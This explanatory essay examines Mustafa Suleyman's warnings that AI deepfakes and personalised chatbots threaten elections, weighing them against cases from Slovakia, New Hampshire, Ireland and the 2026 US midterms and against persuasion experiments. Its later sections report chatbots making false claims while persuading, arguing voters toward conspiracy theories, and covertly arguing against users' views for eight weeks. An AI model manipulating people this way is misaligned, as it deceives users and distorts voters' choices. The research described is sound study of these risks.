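# Mustafa Suleyman on AI disinformation, deepfakes and threats to democratic elections

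## Suleyman's argument that cheap fakes threaten shared truth

In 2023 and 2024, the British entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman warned that AI would damage elections and erode the facts that citizens of a democracy share. He made the case at length in *The Coming Wave*, a book he wrote with the publisher Michael Bhaskar and published in September 2023, and repeated it in articles, podcasts and conference panels over the following months. He mainly feared that anyone would be able to make a convincing fake of a politician, and that chatbots would argue with voters individually, adapting to each one. Both fears rest on a broader claim about what happens to a society when plausible material costs almost nothing to produce.

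Suleyman dropped out of Oxford to help start a telephone counselling service, and later worked on human rights policy with the Mayor of London. In 2010 he founded the AI company DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Google bought it in 2014, and in 2019 he moved to a policy post at the parent company. He left in 2022 to start Inflection AI with Karén Simonyan and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Its product was Pi, a chatbot designed as a supportive companion. In March 2024 he became chief executive of Microsoft AI. He wrote the book and gave his interviews of 2023 and January 2024 while he was head of Inflection, which had about forty employees when the book appeared. The paperback came out in 2025, when he was at Microsoft.

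Synthetic media means text, images, audio or video that AI has made or altered. O'Reilly's *The Impact of Synthetic Content* uses much the same definition. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads on purpose. Misinformation is false or misleading information whether or not anyone means to deceive, though in chapter 10 of the book Suleyman and Bhaskar mostly use the word for the unintentional kind. They claim that cheap synthetic media adds to both at once. A propagandist posts a fake, and people who believe it share it in good faith.

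### The argument of chapter 10

In the glossary of *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar define "fragility amplifiers", also the title of Chapter 10, as uses and effects of new technology that will "shake the already brittle foundations of the nation-state". The chapter opens with the 2017 WannaCry software attack, which locked computers across Britain's National Health Service and elsewhere and cost up to $8 billion worldwide. The attackers had built it on a tool that leaked from an American security agency, and a 22-year-old, Marcus Hutchins, halted it by registering a web address for $10.69. Suleyman fears this pattern, in which a powerful tool leaks from its makers and a small group uses it against institutions that everyone takes for granted. He applies the pattern to autonomous weapons, disinformation, laboratory accidents and job losses, and argues that these pressures will arrive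 together and make one another worse. Fakes are one of several pressures, so his argument does not require them to bring down a state on their own. A reader on the blog survival8 (2026) fairly summarises the chapter as being about amplification and stopping short of predicting collapse.

Suleyman's argument about information starts from a claim he and Bhaskar make in chapter 1, that almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use and then spreads widely. He applied this to influence in a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, in the week the book came out. He said social media had let anybody function as "an entire newspaper from the '90's", a power that had belonged to publishers whom regulators could hold to account. The next wave, he said, would do for action what social media had done for broadcasting. Models would operate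 other software, deal with other AIs and persuade people, until an individual had something like the power of an organisation or even a state.

The premise is open to attack because cheap action is not necessarily effective. Someone with a thousand software agents still needs an audience, and every rival can deploy a thousand too. Suleyman also told Wiblin that he had in mind future models, two to four orders of magnitude beyond those of 2023, and that the free release of Meta's Llama 2 model had not materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

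Suleyman's second premise is that once anyone can make realistic synthetic media, it will flood public debate. He expects this to happen on a scale no earlier propagandist could manage, and the book gives the hypothetical example of a forged video of a candidate appearing three days before a vote. Karoline Edtstadler, then Austria's minister for the EU and the constitution, made a similar argument at a Davos panel in January 2024, which the World Economic Forum recorded. She said that influencing the Brexit vote had cost about €200 million and that the same job would now cost €1,000. She gave no source for either figure, and her comparison assumes that spending on content moved votes, which is disputed.

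Demand and distribution may limit false stories more than production costs do. A forger could already use ordinary software to slow down a clip or cut a sentence out of it, producing what researchers call a cheapfake. People who want to believe the worst of an opponent have never needed a good forgery. Attention remains scarce, and Tonello, Dimitrova and colleagues (2026) trace how deepfakes on X, Facebook and TikTok exploit the way users engage with posts. This suggests that the platforms' choices about what to promote matter at least as much as the forger's costs.

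Counting fakes does not settle whether they threaten shared truth. O'Reilly repeats a Europol prediction that up to 90 percent of online content could be synthetic by 2026, but that figure would include product pictures and translated menus as well as forgeries. According to the Munich Security Conference, an estimated 90 percent of deepfakes are sexually explicit images and videos made without the subject's consent. Disinformation actors use these to drive women out of politics. This harms democracy in a way that Suleyman's account of false belief does not quite capture, since a picture can humiliate its target even when every viewer knows it is fake.

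Suleyman next points to the people who already want such tools. In chapter 10 he and Bhaskar report that more than seventy countries run disinformation campaigns. They say that China is catching up with Russia, that Turkey and Iran are building up their skills, and that the CIA also has experience with the practice. This is the least speculative premise, because it assumes only that existing operators will adopt a cheaper method. Its weakness is that a count of campaigns measures effort, so an operation that nobody reads counts as much as a successful one.

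The fourth premise, that institutions are already weak, comes mainly from chapter 9. Suleyman describes the state there as a bargain in which citizens let it monopolise force in return for order and public services. He argues that inequality, stagnant incomes and falling trust have strained that bargain, so a shock that a healthier society would absorb could do lasting harm. Nick Clegg, the former British politician who was then Meta's president of global affairs, disputed the usual diagnosis on the same World Economic Forum panel, saying that academic research often finds that partisan newspapers and cable channels drive polarisation. If Clegg is right, institutions are weak, but a new source of fakes adds little to that weakness. Meta had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it may still be correct.

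Suleyman concludes from these premises that the shared basis of knowledge and trust may fail. The objection is that people adapt. Leo Varadkar, then Ireland's prime minister and himself the subject of deepfakes advertising cryptocurrency, told the Davos audience that voters might return to public broadcasters and long-established newspapers, and might want to meet candidates in person again. He still expected AI to reduce trust on balance. People who adapt by doubting every recording will also doubt genuine ones, a drawback he did not dwell on.

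### The "Infocalypse"

Suleyman and Bhaskar call the end state an "Infocalypse", which they define as "the point at which society can no longer manage a torrent of sketchy material". They write that the information system that supports knowledge, trust and social cohesion then falls apart. The technologist Aviv Ovadya had already used the word in 2016 to warn that online platforms were rewarding false and sensational material faster than anyone could correct it. The political adviser and writer Nina Schick brought it to more readers in a 2020 book on deepfakes. Blinkist's *Deepfakes and the Infocalypse*, a summary of Schick's book, presents the collapse as something a society can still prepare for, and warns of an "information apocalypse" if it does not.

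To show what such a collapse would involve, Suleyman quotes in chapter 10 from William Galston's *Is Seeing Still Believing?* (2020), a report from the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. The passage lists harms that deepfakes could cause, including manipulated elections, weaker journalism, deeper social divisions and lasting damage to candidates' reputations. It includes no estimate of how likely any of these harms is, and Suleyman adds none.

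The definition of "Infocalypse" also describes a threshold, but Suleyman and Bhaskar do not say how to measure whether a country has crossed it. Falling trust in newspapers or a rising share of voters who reject a certified result might count, but both have causes that predate synthetic media. As it stands, the term expresses a fear more than a prediction, and only the argument's narrower claims about deepfakes and persuasion are testable.

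Some readers found the whole book too dark. Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain who reviewed it for an Air University journal, praised its research but judged it "overly alarmist". He thought its tone did little to overcome what Suleyman calls pessimism aversion, the habit among leaders of dismissing bad news. Suleyman and Bhaskar (2025) in effect answer this criticism in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave*: "Just because consequences are difficult to predict doesn't mean we shouldn't try." That defends the attempt to forecast, but it doesn't tell a reader how much weight to give this forecast.

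### From September 2023 to Davos

Suleyman emphasised elections in his first statements around publication. Writing in Fortune (2023) on 5 September, he accepted that AI would have consequences for the nation-state but said that people would first feel its impact at the next election, referring to the American presidential race. He feared that AI would fill the information space with deepfakes and "targeted, adaptive misinformation". Adaptive misinformation goes beyond a fixed, forged video because the message changes with the person who reads it.

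In his interview with Wiblin that week, Suleyman explained why the book dwells so much on the state. He said that talk of superintelligence had put policymakers off for years, but that national security officials listened when he spoke of misuse, hostile groups and threats to the nation-state, and he had framed the book with that in mind. The framing may still be true, but he chose to stress "fragility" partly to suit his audience. Evidence that fakes had affected an election would fall well short of showing that they endangered a state.

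In the same conversation, he left most of the response to governments. He told 80,000 Hours that Inflection, as a company, could not do much about misinformation. It did not sell other developers access to its model for generating content, and otherwise it was mainly trying not to add to the harm. He also wanted the large AI companies to forbid the use of their models for electioneering, meaning efforts to win votes for a candidate or party. His reason at this stage was that avoiding the damage was worth losing some useful information about candidates.

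"I don't think there's any real harm at this stage," Suleyman said in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, published on 6 September 2023. Chatbots could produce alarming sentences, but they could not yet do much. He still called for a ban on AI in election campaigns, because he would rather act too early and lose some innovation than act too late. He was arguing for precaution and did not claim that AI had already corrupted a vote.

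On 11 September, Suleyman debated the historian Yuval Noah Harari in London, an event The Economist released as *Mustafa Suleyman & Yuval Noah Harari* (2023). Harari warned of a different danger, that control would pass from people to a non-human intelligence. He said a printing press or a radio can only copy what a human has composed, whereas AI can produce new ideas and make decisions. According to the event transcript, Suleyman replied that these tools are not autonomous by default. Developers choose which abilities to build, and he thought it a mistake to read intentions into the models. If Suleyman is right, protecting shared truth means restraining the people who hold the tools. The danger Harari describes is harder to police because the AI itself takes part in public conversation.

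Later that month, at the Council on Foreign Relations panel *The AI Power Paradox*, Suleyman said that AI had more potential to destabilise open societies and to entrench power in authoritarian ones. He argued that models become easier to control as they grow. Inflection had trained Pi to argue against conspiracy theories, and a Chinese developer could censor a model by the same means, removing the Tiananmen Square massacre from its answers. His fellow panellist Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, qualified the claim in line with the book's fourth premise. He said AI was "very deeply dangerous" for dysfunctional democracies, but much less so for those with working institutions and a sound social contract. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was less sure. She shared the worry about autocracies but thought that digital tools could also let citizens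 take part in politics on an unprecedented scale.

By January 2024 Suleyman was giving more attention to the benefits. On the Davos panel with Clegg, Edtstadler and Varadkar, he repeated his argument about cost, speaking of "the plummeting cost of power" and calling the result massively destabilising. He also predicted millions of AIs, each reflecting the values of the company, party or movement that built it. The moderator, Andrew Ross Sorkin, asked whether that would undermine society. Suleyman answered, "It will do both simultaneously," because the same systems would make accurate, personal and up-to-date information easier to get. He argued that an assistant funded by advertising serves the advertiser, while one that its user pays for is more likely to offer a balanced view. Clegg objected that advertising lets a farmer in Bangladesh use the same service as a banker on Wall Street.

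Dmytro Kuleba, then Ukraine's foreign minister, said on that panel that a search engine shows its user several opinions, but an assistant gives a single answer. He said a state with enough money could flood the internet with propaganda until assistants absorbed its version of events, a risk that has little to do with fakes. The many competing AIs that Suleyman forecasts would partly address this risk by giving people a choice of sources, but people might still use only one, and the sources might disagree on basic facts.

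His reason for keeping AI out of politics had also shifted. At a separate Davos session on 17 January, which the World Economic Forum also recorded, he predicted that within three to five years some AIs would be "really equivalent to digital people", and that many humans would want to give them rights. He granted that an AI might give every voter factual information, and he expected the accuracy of models to rise from around 80 or 85 percent to 99 percent or more within three years. He still wanted them out of elections, on the principle that democracy is for humans. Greater accuracy does not weaken that objection as it would one based on deception. This position brings him closer to Harari than he had been in September.

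The paperback of *The Coming Wave* came out in 2025 with a new afterword and Suleyman's Microsoft title in his biography. Suleyman and Bhaskar kept the chapter on fragility amplifiers, so its argument remains in print while Suleyman runs one of the largest suppliers of the technology it describes.

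## Deepfakes in elections: his scenario and what happened in 2024 and since

In his September 2023 Fortune article, Suleyman described the election he feared. Three days before a presidential vote, a deepfake video of a candidate using a racist slur spreads on social media. The best detection software fails to catch it. The campaign denies it, but people trust what they have seen. The candidate's polling collapses, swing states change sides and the opponent wins.

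A forger needs a good deal of luck to swing an election with a deepfake. Many voters must see the fake and believe it, and nobody can have convincingly rebutted it by polling day. It must also sway enough votes to change the result, which in practice means the race must already be close.

In the same article, Suleyman wrote that extreme cases like the slur video were less of a problem than plausible situations that someone exaggerates or distorts. This threat is more realistic but harder to test, because viewers may never learn which part of a half-truth was false. He also wrote that AI fakery was "already influencing outcomes" in America. He mentioned doctored videos of members of Congress but did not connect them to any result. His claim about outcomes is hard to reconcile with his remark to Axios, published a day later, that he saw no real harm yet.

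### Fakes in the last days of a campaign

The closest case to his scenario occurred in Slovakia, only weeks after he published it. On 28 September 2023, two days before a parliamentary election, a clip appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová. The conversation never took place. Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, and commentators asked whether a deepfake had swung an election for the first time.

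*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) traced the clip's spread almost hour by hour. Just after noon, Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, forwarded it to his Telegram channel, where it drew about 13,000 views. Around three o'clock, Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook, where it drew about 50,000 more. A fact-checker at the news agency AFP put the total above 100,000. The police published a warning about an hour after Marček's post, AFP published a rebuttal shortly before ten that evening, and Facebook flagged the clip the same day. The clip was crude, with still photographs, poor sound and subtitles to make the words clear.

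The rebuttal was therefore quick, but Slovak law limited its reach. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) explain in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that the clip arrived during a silence period, when the media may not discuss election developments. They still reject the idea that the clip decided the result. Only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government before the vote, and more than half already believed stories about election manipulation, so the clip told many listeners what they already thought. Pro-Kremlin websites had been cultivating that audience for over a decade.

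Part of the case that the fake decided the election rests on exit polls that showed Šimečka ahead. De Nadal and Jančárik attribute much of the polls' error to Fico supporters who would not talk to pollsters. Besides, exit polls survey people who have just voted, so a fake that changed votes should have changed the exit polls too.

*The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, a paper written in early 2024, argues the opposite, that the clip brought disenchanted voters out for Fico. This is plausible, since it is easier to rouse a sympathiser than to convert an opponent, but the paper calls its analysis speculative for lack of data. No one knows how many people heard the clip, because it also spread by chain email and private message.

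The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), in which the American communications regulator fined the political consultant Steve Kramer $6 million, describes how he used deepfake phone calls in New Hampshire. Kramer wrote a script, and an acquaintance produced it in a clone of President Biden's voice for $150. On 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary, a calling firm placed 9,581 calls to potential voters for him. The voice told them to save their vote for November. The caller ID pointed to a former chair of the state Democratic party, who was not involved.

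People who received the call rang her about it, and she passed their complaints to the attorney general. State leaders quickly issued a joint warning. Scanlan (2024), in *Testimony of David Scanlan, New Hampshire Secretary of State*, estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 Democratic voters had received the call, and said it was hard to know whether any had stayed at home. AllSides' *Voter turnout for New Hampshire primary exceeds secretary of state prediction* (2024) gives 121,152 Democratic ballots, against the 88,000 that Scanlan had predicted. Turnout might have been higher still without the calls, so the high figure does not prove that they failed. If each of the 9,581 calls in the FCC's figure had kept a different voter at home, the loss would have equalled at most about 8 percent of the ballots cast.

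The legal consequences were uneven. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. According to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025), a jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 criminal charges in June 2025, after he testified that he had meant the calls as a warning about AI. He lost a civil suit by the League of Women Voters without appearing in court. The judge awarded damages to three voters and barred him from making deceptive AI calls about politics again. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* observes that the New Hampshire call stood out in 2024 partly because nobody repeated it. Fear of punishment or the small return on the effort may explain why nobody did.

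The most polished of these fakes appeared in Ireland in October 2025, days before the presidential election. A Facebook account called RTÉ News AI posted what looked like a bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) describes a synthetic newsreader announcing that Connolly, the front-runner, had withdrawn. The video also included footage of Connolly appearing to confirm it and a synthetic correspondent telling viewers that Friday's vote was cancelled. EDMO Ireland quoted the fact-checker Aidan O'Brien, who found the video's attention to detail well beyond that of earlier examples.

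The video stayed up for almost 12 hours and drew nearly 30,000 views but fewer than 200 shares. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed it after a newspaper contacted the company. Connolly had led her nearest rival 38 percent to 20 in the polls, and the Irish Examiner's *45% of those who spoiled their votes opposed all three presidential candidates* (2026) calls her win a landslide. The video had almost no chance of overturning a lead that large, so her victory shows little about how it would affect a close race.

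The slow removal is more worrying because it was not unusual. Platforms acted on only 13 of the 85 posts from the campaign that researchers flagged as electoral disinformation, according to The Irish Times' *Online platforms did not remove disinformation posts during 2025 presidential election* (2026).

The kind of lie also affects how easily it can be disproved. Connolly could disprove her supposed withdrawal by continuing to campaign, and New Hampshire officials could tell voters that the primary was open to them. A recording of something a candidate allegedly said in private is much harder to disprove. The slur video in Suleyman's scenario would be hard to disprove for the same reason as the Slovak clip, whose effect remains the most disputed of these cases.

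### Counting AI in the 2024 elections

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, made the most sustained attempt to count such cases. Its May 2024 report found signs of AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, or about one in six. Each election counts once, whether it saw a single fake or hundreds.

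CETaS then counted individual items that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections, which it monitored in June and July 2024. The IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports 16 confirmed viral cases in Britain, and CETaS found 11 in the other two contests combined. The American presidential campaign produced far more, though the final CETaS report, quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, described the volume as "relatively moderate".

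The lead author, Sam Stockwell, summed up the work for a British parliamentary committee in January 2025, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*. He reported no conclusive evidence that AI-made falsehoods had meaningfully affected any result in 2024. He said this was because false statements by politicians and influencers far outnumbered AI fakes, and because the people who consumed the fakes often agreed with them already.

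Other researchers reached similar figures using different methods. *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay by Simon and Altay (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, collects most of these figures.

| Sample from the 2024 election cycle | AI's share |
|---|---|
| 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India | About 1 percent |
| Content that professional fact-checkers reviewed in Bangladesh | 1.9 percent |
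| Election misinformation that the News Literacy Project collected in the US | About 6 percent |
| 1,695 fact-checks by the organisation Logically Facts | 1.35 percent |
| Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms during elections worldwide | Under 1 percent |

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections and judged whether its maker had meant to deceive. They found no such intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Some of these were parody, and in one, a candidate with laryngitis had openly used a clone of his own voice. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that hiring a video editor or voice actor to produce similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

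This is a good argument against blaming AI for those 39 fakes. It is weaker against Suleyman's claim about cost, because a few hundred dollars is trivial for a campaign but enough to deter a bored individual or anyone who wants a thousand versions. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that AI does not lower the cost of reaching an audience.

All these counts include only fakes that somebody has noticed and recognised as AI. CETaS worked from public reporting, and Meta's figure depends on what fact-checkers chose to examine. Robert Barca, who checked the Slovak clip for AFP, told Kőváry Sólymos that he knew of no affordable and reliable way to detect AI-made audio. The counts are therefore most likely to miss the kind of fake in Suleyman's scenario, which fools the detectors.

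AI-generated text is even harder to count. Ahmed (2026) describes in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to write almost 100 fabricated stories under the names of seven invented reporters. Legitimate outlets published the stories before OpenAI exposed the operation.

A low percentage also doesn't show how many people saw the fakes, since one item in a thousand may be the one that most people see. Even a tiny effect can be decisive. If a fake reached 100,000 voters, roughly the number of views the Slovak clip had, and changed one vote in a hundred, it would change 1,000 votes. An opinion poll with a margin of error of three points could not detect that change, but it would decide a race separated by a few hundred votes.

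Simon and Altay accept much of this. They think the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects, because a mass swing would have left traces in polls and turnout, but does not rule out subtler ones. National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute urges action after widespread election disinformation campaigns* quotes Stockwell as reassured by a "lack of evidence" that AI had changed a result, which is a weaker claim than saying it had changed none. Stockwell (2025), in *Lessons Learned*, also relays CETaS's call to make platforms share data on harmful disinformation campaigns. Without such data, outsiders can do little to improve the counts.

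Even so, the 2024 record counts heavily against Suleyman's forecast in its strong form. He had told American readers that they would first feel AI's impact at their next election, but nothing resembling the slur video in his scenario appeared in that election.

### Doubt about real recordings

Fakes may also do harm by making people doubt what is genuine. The liar's dividend is the benefit someone gains by dismissing real evidence as fake when people know that fakes exist. A politician caught on tape can claim that AI generated the recording, even if nobody has made a deepfake of them.

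There is little evidence that politicians benefit from dismissing embarrassing material as AI-generated. Simon and Altay cite a 2023 experiment by Schiff and colleagues as limited support for the claim that the tactic can help. They doubt that AI adds much to it, because politicians have always denied embarrassing evidence, and supporters who want to believe a denial will accept a flimsy one. They also found no systematic research showing that the excuse had changed a major political story.

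Suspicion of AI fakes can also hurt honest people. Stockwell told the committee that during the 2024 British election, one candidate's profile picture looked AI-edited, which led to a rumour that he did not exist. He was real, and he received abuse over it. In Slovakia, by contrast, politicians passed off a deepfake as authentic. Both cases depended on uncertainty about what is real, and neither fits the usual definition of the liar's dividend.

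Simon and Altay describe a small German experiment from 2024 in which people who had watched a deepfake gave lower credibility ratings to all types of media, even after the researchers told them the clip was fake. Participants also lost confidence in their own ability to tell real from fake, whether they had seen a genuine clip or a manipulated one. This is a small-scale version of the effect Suleyman fears. But each person saw one short clip under controlled conditions, and the researchers did not follow up with participants, so the drop may have worn off within the hour.

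Surveys mostly measure worry. In one survey across eight countries, 84 percent of people said they were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. People with that concern can still trust the news, and Simon and Altay point to international surveys in which people often turn to mainstream outlets even where trust in them is low. Such fears are also not good evidence of an Infocalypse. In Slovakia, up to 54 percent of voters feared election fraud, but parties there had been campaigning on the subject.

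Simon and Altay argue that alarmist talk about AI and elections could reduce trust in democracy, and Stockwell cautioned the committee against negative speculation for the same reason. The criticism applies to Suleyman, who told a large readership that AI was already changing outcomes without naming one it had changed.

### The elections of 2026

British officials still see a deepfake in the last days of a campaign as a threat. Vijay Rangarajan, chief executive of the UK's Electoral Commission, told a panel in October 2026 that if something like the Connolly video appeared in a British election, it would "move a significant amount of votes". He was speaking five months after the May elections in Scotland, Wales and parts of England, and his wording suggests that Britain had not yet faced such a case. The Irish case does not support an effect as large as he predicted. *UK Election Watchdog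 Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports that the commission is building a system to alert candidates within three hours of a significant deepfake appearing online, about a quarter of the time the Connolly video was up.

A review of political advertising on Meta and Google, which Simon and Altay cite, found no widespread use of AI to deceive voters in the 2024 US general election. For the midterms of November 2026, however, campaigns and their allies used AI openly and often. Solender (2026) reports in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 AI-generated ads and $137 million in spending on them by 11 October, mostly from Republicans.

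That works out to more than $600,000 an ad, presumably almost all of it for airtime. Well-funded groups can pay for that, but the lone forger in Suleyman's scenario has to rely on strangers to share the clip.

Many of these ads match his remark about plausible distortions. A group allied with Senate Republicans used reports that Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia had spent campaign money on hair and makeup as the basis for deepfakes of him having beauty treatments, and did not disclose that they were made with AI. In Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible with a crayon. An ad in Michigan put the Democratic candidate Abdul El-Sayed into an invented family photograph, though it disclosed the use of AI both in writing and aloud. Viewers may know that such a scene is artificial and still form the impression its makers wanted.

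Viewers who are unsure whether something is real will struggle to check. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed reports that most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even material they had produced themselves. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, found experts worried that voters would start to doubt genuine footage as well.

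Wesleyan's count stops more than three weeks before polling day, and it measures what campaigns bought rather than whether viewers believed it. The election results can't show whether the fake ads worked either, because a candidate who lost after a run of them may have been losing anyway, and in the closest races the same groups were also spending heavily on ordinary attack ads.

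## Personalised persuasion: experiments and real campaigns

In his Fortune article *Ban the use of AI in elections* (2023), Suleyman also warned that "targeted, adaptive misinformation" could emotionally manipulate "even savvy voters". Unlike an attack ad, which looks the same to everyone who sees it, a targeted chatbot starts with some knowledge of the voter, and an adaptive one adjusts its argument as the voter replies.

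A persuasive chatbot is harder to answer than a deepfake because the chatbot can argue from true statements instead of fabricating evidence. A fact-checker can show that a recording is fake, but only the user sees a private chat, which may contain no false sentence to correct. AIhub quotes David Rand, a computational social scientist who worked on two of the main studies in this field, as saying that arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them, while Suleyman's phrase covers both.

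In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Suleyman proposed judging AI systems by what they can do, and one of his test questions was "How persuasive are they of other humans?"

Suleyman's warning depends on four claims: that AI can change political views, that tailoring a message to a person makes it more persuasive, that the effect lasts until people vote, and that it reaches voters outside experiments. Researchers have strong evidence that AI can change views, but very little that it reaches voters outside experiments.

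### Changing minds in experiments

Before the 2024 American presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to chat for about six minutes with a bot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of political ads tested in 2016 and 2020. Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump bot shifted by more than two points. In the experiments around the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, the shifts were around ten points.

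These are points on a preference scale, not votes, so someone who moves from 10 to 14 out of 100 still votes for Trump. Nature Asia (2025) also notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the result may not carry over to a real campaign.

In a larger study in Science, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 points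 among people who initially opposed the statement.

The models were most persuasive when they were told to supply facts and evidence. When they tried moral reframing, which puts a case in terms of the listener's own values, they were less persuasive than when they were simply told to persuade. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. In these conversations, the models persuaded people mostly with information, rather than with the emotional manipulation Suleyman had stressed.

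Much of that information was wrong. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. But the errors don't seem to be what persuaded people. A model told to fabricate information made more false claims but was no more convincing. Rand told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that lies are not more compelling than the truth.

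Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative. This is the most direct test of Suleyman's claim about "misinformation", and it supports him. The study also points to a safeguard, because instructing the model to use only accurate information made its case for the conspiracy much less persuasive. Later corrections also reversed the increase in belief.

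The most demanding comparison, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), tested AI against human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders.

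Speed explains most of the gap. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the debaters disappeared. This fits Suleyman's broader argument about cheap content, since the AI's lead came from producing more of it.

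The same study gives some support to his remark about savvy voters. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it wrote was false.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people. They found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, and that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

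### What tailoring adds

Campaigns have long tried to fit messages to individuals, a practice known as microtargeting. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, explain that its value is disputed because it can work only if people respond differently to the same message, and some earlier research questions whether they do. Language models remove the older practical obstacle, the labour of profiling people and writing to each of them.

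Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured the gain from personalisation separately. The simplest version gave the model a participant's opening opinion and a written explanation of it. For more elaborate versions, they trained models on those details and nine facts such as age, gender and party. Across all versions, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no single method added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that microtargeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

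The evidence is stronger for the "adaptive" half of Suleyman's phrase. In the Science study, a conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5. But a conversation also contains more material, so not all of that gain comes from adapting to the reader. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction.

This evidence does not rule out more effective targeting. The experiments tested targeting based on a few facts about a stranger, far less than an assistant could learn from years of private conversations. For now, voters have more to fear from how much a chatbot says than from how much it knows about them.

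### How long the effect lasts

About a month after their conversations with GPT-4o, participants in the Science study retained between 36 and 42 percent of the original shift. Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the shift in their study remained after more than a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues went back to their participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

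A campaign can avoid much of this fading by talking to people in the last week before the election. Fading matters more for Suleyman's larger fear, the slow loss of shared facts, because a shift that mostly disappears within a year would have to be renewed constantly. It is an open question whether repeated conversations would renew the shift or add to it.

### Reaching voters outside a study

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into two steps: receiving a message and then accepting it. In experiments, researchers pay people to receive the message.

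Kalla also worked on the study that did most to relax that condition. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

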